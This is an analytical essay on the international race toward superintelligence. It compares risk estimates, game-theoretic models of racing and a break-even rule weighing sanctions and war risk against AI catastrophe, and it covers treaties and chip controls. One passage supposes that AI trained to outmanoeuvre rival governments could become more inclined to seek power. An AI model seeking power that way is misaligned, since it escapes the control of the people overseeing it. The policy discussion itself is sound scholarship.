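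The first two figures come from a forecasting tournament that Karger and colleagues describe in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events in general. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave his estimate to BBC Radio 4, and Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his at an Axios event. MIRI's view is even more extreme, but it is conditional on somebody building superintelligence with present methods, which MIRI thinks would kill everyone.

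Part of the spread comes from differences in the questions, since an outcome can be very bad without causing human extinction. But superforecasters and specialists in the same tournament differed by a factor of eight on the same question. Neither group has a track record of predicting human extinction. All these estimates predate the events of 2026.

The estimates in the table all include some risk that would exist even if AI were developed slowly, so none of them measures the risk that racing adds. If the chance of catastrophe were 10% with a race and 4% without one, the race would add 6 percentage points.

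### Is racing in anyone's interest?

Many supporters of racing accept that it is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model this view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. They then change the payoffs in three steps. The table shows one side's payoffs, and only the order of the numbers within each row is meant to matter.

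| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Only we race | Both race | Only they race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects the catastrophic risks and the lack of time to reduce them. If development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. Finding out that a model is dangerous also helps little if competition prevents its developer from stopping. Laws and treaties take time as well, and the secrecy of a race makes public debate harder.

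The second change comes from doubts that winning would bring lasting dominance. A small lead may not be enough, and rivals could steal the leader's models, learn from their outputs or sabotage its data centres. If AI began to improve itself very quickly, the leader might get far ahead but lose control of its own systems, and then no country would dominate.

Finally, countries that cooperate could share safety research, inspect each other's projects and punish cheating. Mutual restraint then becomes the best outcome for each side. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody leaves to chase a hare. Restraint makes sense for each side if the other will probably show it too.

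The third step matters most. In the third row, a government does as well by racing alone as it does under mutual restraint, and it still does better by racing if its rival races. A government with any doubt about its rival would therefore race. Racing is never the worse choice here, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that it is no longer strictly better in every case. Restraint has an advantage only once cooperation makes mutual restraint worth more than racing alone.

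The amount of trust that restraint requires depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. If the numbers in the last row are taken literally and p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above one third. If mutual restraint were worth 3.5 instead of 5, the payoffs would be in the same order, but p would have to be above two thirds.

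The payoffs may also understate the harm of racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, but leave this out of the tables. If a race between two countries were worth −1, restraint would be better whatever the rival did. But a rival racing alone could also cause a disaster, so the payoff for that outcome might need to be lower too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race.

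### The case for speed

Even if nothing goes wrong, delaying advanced AI could mean more deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about 6 million deaths that it could have prevented. The true figure could be far lower, because existing models can already help medical research and a limit on superintelligence need not stop them. But it might be higher if superintelligence could cure diseases that people and weaker AI cannot.

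Supporters of faster AI development also argue that safety researchers need powerful models to study and to help with their work. This is partly true, since methods that work on weak models may fail on strong ones. But it is a better reason to build each generation of models than to rush to the next.

The strongest reason to race is fear that a rival will win otherwise. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China would sign a treaty and then cheat, while American courts would make American companies obey it. They compare this cheating to Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms control agreements. They add that China, being behind, would gain from any agreement that slowed the leader. They conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible and deny China chips, software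 and expertise.

Being behind could also give China a reason to keep an agreement. If superintelligence would let the winner dominate everyone else, the country more likely to lose has the most to gain from a halt that stops both sides. Whether China would comply depends largely on how likely it would be to get caught cheating.

Dodge and Hochberg consider inspections nearly hopeless, because the same model can write both legal briefs and fraudulent emails. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, disagrees. Miotti (2026) points out in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that a few companies dominate the production of advanced chips and that large data centres are visible from space. The Federation of American Scientists has used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

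They are partly talking about different things, because it is much easier to count data centres than to know what they are running. The Cold War record is similarly mixed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons, but it also destroyed its intermediate-range missiles under American inspection. A large training site is about as hard to hide as a missile base, while the software inside is easier to hide, as the biological weapons programme was. There is also some tension in Dodge and Hochberg's position, since they think chip controls can hold China back, and tracking chips would help to enforce a treaty too. Miotti accepts that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

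It is also unclear whether China is racing towards superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investment supported the idea. The study is more than a year old, and it would not include secret projects. But if its finding still holds, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing.

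### Slowing down without stopping

Some people inside the industry want a way to slow down without committing to a ban. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technology and rules for controlling how fast the most advanced AI improves as AI systems take over more of the research. The statement had 1,134 signatures that day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later reached 1,171. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

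The signatories want the option to slow down but don't say when anyone should use it. They describe companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure," which is good evidence that people in the industry feel they are racing, whatever the Chinese government intends.

Amodei went further in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

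According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies shape rules to keep out smaller competitors. The charge is partly convincing, because Anthropic could afford testing and paperwork that might put a start-up out of business, although lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York did. It is less convincing as an objection to the waiting period, which would mainly slow the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic. A rule that benefits the company behind it can still make AI safer.

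If only the United States adopted Amodei's plan, the race would probably be safer but would still be unregulated internationally. The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average. Three American pauses of 75 days would add up to slightly more than that, so they could erase the lead if Chinese developers kept working. The lead would shrink more slowly if Chinese developers depend on copying American models, because they would also have to wait for new ones.

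## How can the two sets of costs be compared?

One way is to add up the deaths that each choice would cause, multiplying uncertain deaths by their probability. By this method, deaths from sanctions matter far less than any change in the risk of war between great powers. But nobody knows whether that risk would rise or fall, or by how much.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a group of governments wants to slow an AI race with broad sanctions, backed by threats to sabotage or attack AI projects. On deaths alone, the plan is worth trying only if

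**s × r × A > N × m × T + w × W**

The left side is the number of deaths the plan would prevent on average, and the right side is the number it would cause. The letters mean:

- s: the chance that the plan slows the race
- r: how far the risk of an AI catastrophe falls if the race slows
- A: deaths in an AI catastrophe
- N: the number of people under sanctions
- m: the share of them that sanctions kill each year
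- T: how many years the sanctions last
- w: the net change in the risk of war
- W: deaths in the war

If the sanctions cover 100 million people for five years and kill 0.02% of them a year, they kill 100,000 people. This example uses a rate a little below what the 2025 study in *The Lancet Global Health* implies, because the study's estimate is probably too high. If the plan also raises the chance of a war that would kill a billion people by one percentage point, that adds 10 million deaths on average, bringing the right side to 10.1 million.

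If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, s × r has to exceed about 0.13%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count anything that kills at least 100 million people as a catastrophe, and if it would kill exactly 100 million, s × r has to exceed about 10%.

Delaney's 25% can serve as a value for s, although he was judging Chinese threats and attacks against American projects, not sanctions. The race would then have to become safer by about 0.5 percentage points if a catastrophe would kill everyone, or 40 points if it would kill 100 million. (The 42% that his premises imply for a six-month delay would lower these thresholds to 0.3 and 24.)

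If the AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is right, slowing the race would need to remove only a tenth of the risk to lower it by half a percentage point. But the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and on that view even removing the whole risk would not be enough. Almost no one thinks the risk is large enough to fall by 40 points.

A can also be an average of the two extreme sizes of catastrophe. If one catastrophe in ten killed everyone and the rest killed 100 million people, A would be 890 million, and r would have to exceed about 4.5 points.

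A bigger catastrophe makes it more valuable to slow the race, but it may not make governments any more willing to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows why by comparing an AI race with a nuclear standoff. In the standoff, a first strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

**(I + (1 − π) × D) / π**

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of striking. If π is 50% and I is 10 units, the prize has to be worth 120 units when D is 100, and 220 when D is 200. The more terrible the war, the stronger the reason to wait. In the AI race, however, a government that waits suffers the same disaster if its rival's AI goes wrong, so D drops out of the decision.

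The model assumes that waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, which is too pessimistic if one side's restraint encourages the other's. But it explains why fear of disaster may not stop a race. It also suggests that sanctions could be useful, because a government can avoid them by stopping, whatever its rival does.

### A small change in war risk outweighs the sanctions

War accounts for 99% of the expected deaths in the example. Raising the chance of such a war by 1 in 10,000 adds as many expected deaths as the five years of sanctions. The table changes only w, with s at 25%.

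| Change in the risk of war (w) | Deaths the plan causes on average | Fall in risk needed if A is 8 billion | Fall in risk needed if A is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 0.005 points | 0.4 points |
| +0.1 points | 1.1 million | 0.06 points | 4.4 points |
| +1 point | 10.1 million | 0.5 points | 40 points |
| +3 points | 30.1 million | 1.5 points | Impossible (over 100) |
| −0.1 points | −900,000 | None | None |

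The guess of one percentage point can be checked against a survey in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). In it, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Their median answers were 5% and 1%, respectively. The median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double the risk, which would add about five points. Adding one point is therefore like adding a one-in-five chance of something as dangerous as that invasion. Missile strikes on a great power's leading AI project could easily be that dangerous, but trade sanctions alone probably wouldn't be.

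Estimates for particular crises vary too much to be of much help. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 experts judged how hypothetical crises might grow, step by step, from 25 deaths to a nuclear attack on an American state. For one crisis with China, their answers differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one expert's figures implied an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's implied a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

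Part of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Reasonable people could easily disagree about whether the chance of escalation at a single step is 10% or 1%. Over five steps, the first estimate gives a 1 in 100,000 chance of the whole sequence, and the second gives 1 in 10 billion.

W is uncertain too. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, cites one team's estimate that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill over 2 billion people and one between Russia and the United States over 5 billion, largely because smoke would block sunlight and cause crops to fail. Another team expects less smoke and a milder outcome. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds that every step in the chain of effects adds uncertainty, especially how cities burn and how people respond to shortages.

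A billion deaths is therefore a rough average. It would be right if four wars in five stayed small and the fifth killed 5 billion people. If the war were certain to stay conventional and kill 10 million people, raising its probability by one percentage point would add 100,000 expected deaths, the same number as the sanctions.

### Racing can cause wars too

In the rule, w is a net change, because slowing the race could prevent a war that the race would have caused. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count planes or missiles, so two rivals may both expect to win a war. One may also enter a confrontation unaware that hackers have compromised its systems.

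*AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that rapid AI progress makes nuclear war more likely for both rational and irrational reasons. Governments keep many of their commitments because they expect to deal with each other again, and they would have less reason to keep them if AI might soon make one government dominant.

Burdette and Demelash consider a preventive war over artificial general intelligence unlikely, but they think a country is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on the technology than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, winning the race might not end the danger of war, and a slowdown that kept any country from getting far ahead could be very valuable.

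However, threats add to the risk of war even if they fail, and they make the race less dangerous only if they work. Suppose the threats add 1 percentage point to the risk of war and slowing the race would remove 3 points. If the threats have a 25% chance of slowing the race, they remove 0.75 points on average, so w is +0.25. If the chance is 80%, they remove 2.4 points on average and w is −1.4. The plan would then be worth trying even if it made AI no safer. At Delaney's 25%, w is negative only if slowing the race removes more than four times the risk that the threats add.

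Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether deterrence or racing carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation, because sabotage under deterrence could escalate to missile strikes, while a race leaves less time to calm a crisis.

They are also unsure whether deterrence would make AI safer overall. Deterrence would give researchers more time, but governments might train AI to outmanoeuvre their rivals, which could make the AI more inclined to seek power. Deterrence could therefore reduce the risk of catastrophe only slightly, or even increase it.

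### Delaney's three scenarios

Delaney compares the options by how good the future would be, without counting deaths. He describes three scenarios:

- Sabotage escalates into a nuclear war between the United States and China. The value of this future depends on how bad the war would be, especially in the long term.
- Sabotage leads to a negotiated slowdown. Its value is the chance of making superintelligence safe with the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the two countries share.
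- China holds back, and the United States races ahead alone. Its value is the chance of making superintelligence safe without the extra time, multiplied by the value of a future that the United States dominates.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a safe future under American dominance is worth 100, a safe shared future 90, a future after nuclear war 10, and a future with unsafe superintelligence 0. If the chance of making superintelligence safe is 50% in a race and 70% with more time, racing is worth 50 and the slowdown 63. If sabotage either brings about the slowdown or ends in nuclear war, it is better than racing as long as the chance of war is below about 25%. If the extra time raised the chance of safety only to 55%, the slowdown would be worth 49.5, and sabotage would be worse than racing even with no risk of war.

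Delaney accepts that reasonable people can disagree greatly about these values, and that milder outcomes are possible, such as a limited war. His method usefully includes political losses. But a Chinese official would presumably score American dominance much lower than 100, so two governments could agree on every probability and still reach opposite conclusions.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

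The break-even rule counts conquest or dictatorship only if they kill people. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a model with the opposite fault, in which defeat by a rival is as bad as nuclear war or an AI takeover. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI, and that a more realistic model could make racing somewhat more tempting, particularly if the risk of catastrophe is low.

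The rule also leaves out the benefits that a slower race would postpone. If each year of delay led to 6 million deaths, as in the earlier example, a 25% chance of a six-month delay would lead to 750,000 deaths on average. That is more than seven times the death toll from the sanctions in the example. Including these deaths raises the threshold for r only slightly, to 0.54 points, because war risk still makes up most of the total.

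### Known deaths and speculative ones

Broad sanctions are very likely to kill people, though the number is uncertain, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. The rule treats both kinds of death alike. If there were no risk of war, it would justify sanctions that killed 100,000 people to cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000, which many people would find monstrous.

Giving the more certain deaths extra weight, by counting every death from sanctions five times, would raise the right side only from 10.1 million to 10.5 million, because most of that total comes from a war that is just as speculative as the AI catastrophe. The extra weight matters far more for plans that carry little risk of war. It doesn't address the moral objection to using civilians' suffering as a means, because that objection doesn't depend on the totals.

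### Tiny chances of vast losses

The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a mugger with no weapon who promises Blaise Pascal a huge reward for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him. But however small the chance that the mugger is honest, the mugger can promise a reward large enough to make the exchange look worthwhile on average.

The break-even rule has the same weakness. At the death rate assumed above, five years of sanctions on a million people would kill 1,000 of them. If there were no risk of war, the rule would justify these sanctions for a 1-in-8-million cut in the chance of extinction, which is too small for anyone to detect.

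Half a percentage point is not tiny in this sense, and people insure their homes against smaller risks. But experts' estimates of the whole risk differ by far more than half a point. The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can define a superintelligence that people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply is a good reason not to dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help anyone estimate r.

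Honest mistakes could also lead to war. Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse" among AI developers, in which the least cautious one decides the outcome for everyone. Governments that might attack a developer face the same problem. If ten of them estimate the danger independently, the one with the highest estimate is the most likely to act, and its estimate is probably too high.

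Another approach is to stop using averages. The Carnegie Endowment's paper quotes a history of the Cuban missile crisis by James Blight and David Welch. The hawks favoured whatever was most likely to get the missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favoured whatever made nuclear war least likely, even if it was less likely to remove the missiles. The doves' rule is harder to follow with AI, because both acting and doing nothing risk a catastrophe.

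### Who bears the costs?

A plan can save lives overall and still leave the people under sanctions worse off. In the example, each of them has a 0.1% chance of dying from the sanctions over five years. If war deaths were spread evenly around the world, the added risk of war would raise everyone's chance of dying by 0.125 percentage points. At the break-even point, the plan reduces everyone's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by about 0.126 percentage points. The overall risk to people elsewhere is therefore roughly unchanged, while the risk to those under sanctions rises by almost 0.1 percentage points.

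For them to break even, r would have to be about 0.9 points instead of 0.5. In practice it would have to be higher still, because a war would probably kill a larger share of them than of people elsewhere.

A government could require that any plan leave the population under sanctions no worse off on average. This test would be fairer than the original rule, but the average would still hide how much more the weakest would suffer.

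### Lives beyond the present

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If the next 100 billion people count as much as those alive today, A rises to 108 billion and the threshold for r falls from 0.5 points to about 0.04 points.

*Extinction of the human species* describes nuclear war as unlikely to cause extinction directly, so counting future people strengthens the case for slowing AI more than the case for avoiding war. This result is fragile, because if just 1% of the wars led to extinction, W would double to about 2 billion, and the threshold would double too.

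Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create people harms anyone. Counting future people also makes the rule more like the case in Bostrom's "Pascal's Mugging", because a very small r can then justify a great deal of harm.

### Would a richer country lose as many people?

The 0.02% figure comes largely from sanctions on poorer countries, and it may be far too high for a country able to build superintelligence. Such a country can probably make more of its own medicine and find more ways to get around banking restrictions. But it may also have a much larger population. At 0.02% a year, five years of sanctions on China's 1.4 billion people would kill 1.4 million, and at a tenth of that rate 140,000. Sanctions on so large an economy would also make some of its trading partners poorer, and the resulting deaths in those countries would have to be counted too.

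Either total is still small compared with 10 million expected deaths from war. The death rate matters more for a country of 100 million people without nuclear weapons. If the plan added 5 percentage points to the risk of a war that would kill a million people, it would add 50,000 expected deaths from war, half as many as the sanctions would cause. For a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, r would have to exceed only 0.6 percentage points. But such a country is less likely to build superintelligence, so stopping it would probably reduce the danger less.

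### Chip controls, agreements and limited sanctions

The same rule can compare milder plans. All the inputs in this table are assumptions.

| Plan | Chance of slowing the race | Deaths from sanctions | Added risk of war | Fall in risk needed if A is 8 billion | Fall in risk needed if A is 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified agreement | 10% | 0 | 0 | Any | Any |
| Chip controls | 25% | About 0 | 0.1 points | 0.05 points | 4 points |
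| Sanctions with exemptions and an end date | 10% | 20,000 | 0.2 points | 0.25 points | 20 points |
| Broad sanctions and threats of attack | 25% | 100,000 | 1 point | 0.5 points | 40 points |

Chip controls compare well because they kill few people, if any. Their main danger may be that they make a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The median expert surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the chance of an invasion by 2030 at 25%. If the controls raised that chance by 2 percentage points, and an invasion would add 5 points to the risk of nuclear catastrophe, the controls would add 0.1 points to that risk. Nobody knows how likely the controls are to slow the AI race enough to matter. But even if their chance of success were only about 2.5%, the reduction in catastrophe risk needed to justify their costs would be no larger than for the harshest plan.

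The third row assumes that exemptions halve the death rate and that the sanctions lapse after two years unless governments renew them. The exemptions would help that much only if regulators protected the banks that handle payments for food and medicine. An end date limits the harm, but the target may decide to wait for it, so the table gives this plan a lower chance of success.

A verified agreement seems the best option if governments can reach one. It should kill nobody, and if it holds, it restrains every country that signs, so it should make AI much safer than slowing one rival would. But even Barnett and Scher admit that a halt would be hard to implement.

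An agreement also needs enforcement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for this and suggest severe economic sanctions as a baseline. If there were a one-in-five chance that a member cheated and the others responded with broad sanctions and threats of attack, the agreement would cause about 2 million deaths on average. To offset those deaths, it would have to reduce risk by as much as the limited sanctions would need to.

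By these figures, a verified agreement ranks first, followed by chip controls, limited sanctions, and finally broad sanctions combined with threats of attack. The order of the first three depends heavily on guesses about how well they would work. The case for ranking the harshest plan last is stronger, because governments could try the milder measures first and add harsher ones only for the extra benefit they bring.

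Suppose chip controls have a 25% chance of slowing the race, and adding broad sanctions and threats raises it to 35%. The sanctions and threats would cause about 9.1 million deaths on average in exchange for those 10 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, r now has to exceed 1.1 points, more than twice the original threshold. If it would kill 100 million people, r has to exceed 91 points.

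Other measures could be worthwhile even if they did not slow the race. For example, Frelinger and Mueller's plan for a more resilient AI industry would be worthwhile under the rule if it made war less likely. Delaney recommends research on making AI safe and on verifying agreements, whichever of his scenarios people prefer.

The nuclear experts also favoured a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. Their median estimate was that it would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter, or about 1.25 percentage points, more than the harshest plan in the table adds. The superforecasters' figures imply a cut of only about 0.15 points. The median expert saw a 15% chance that governments would set up such a network.
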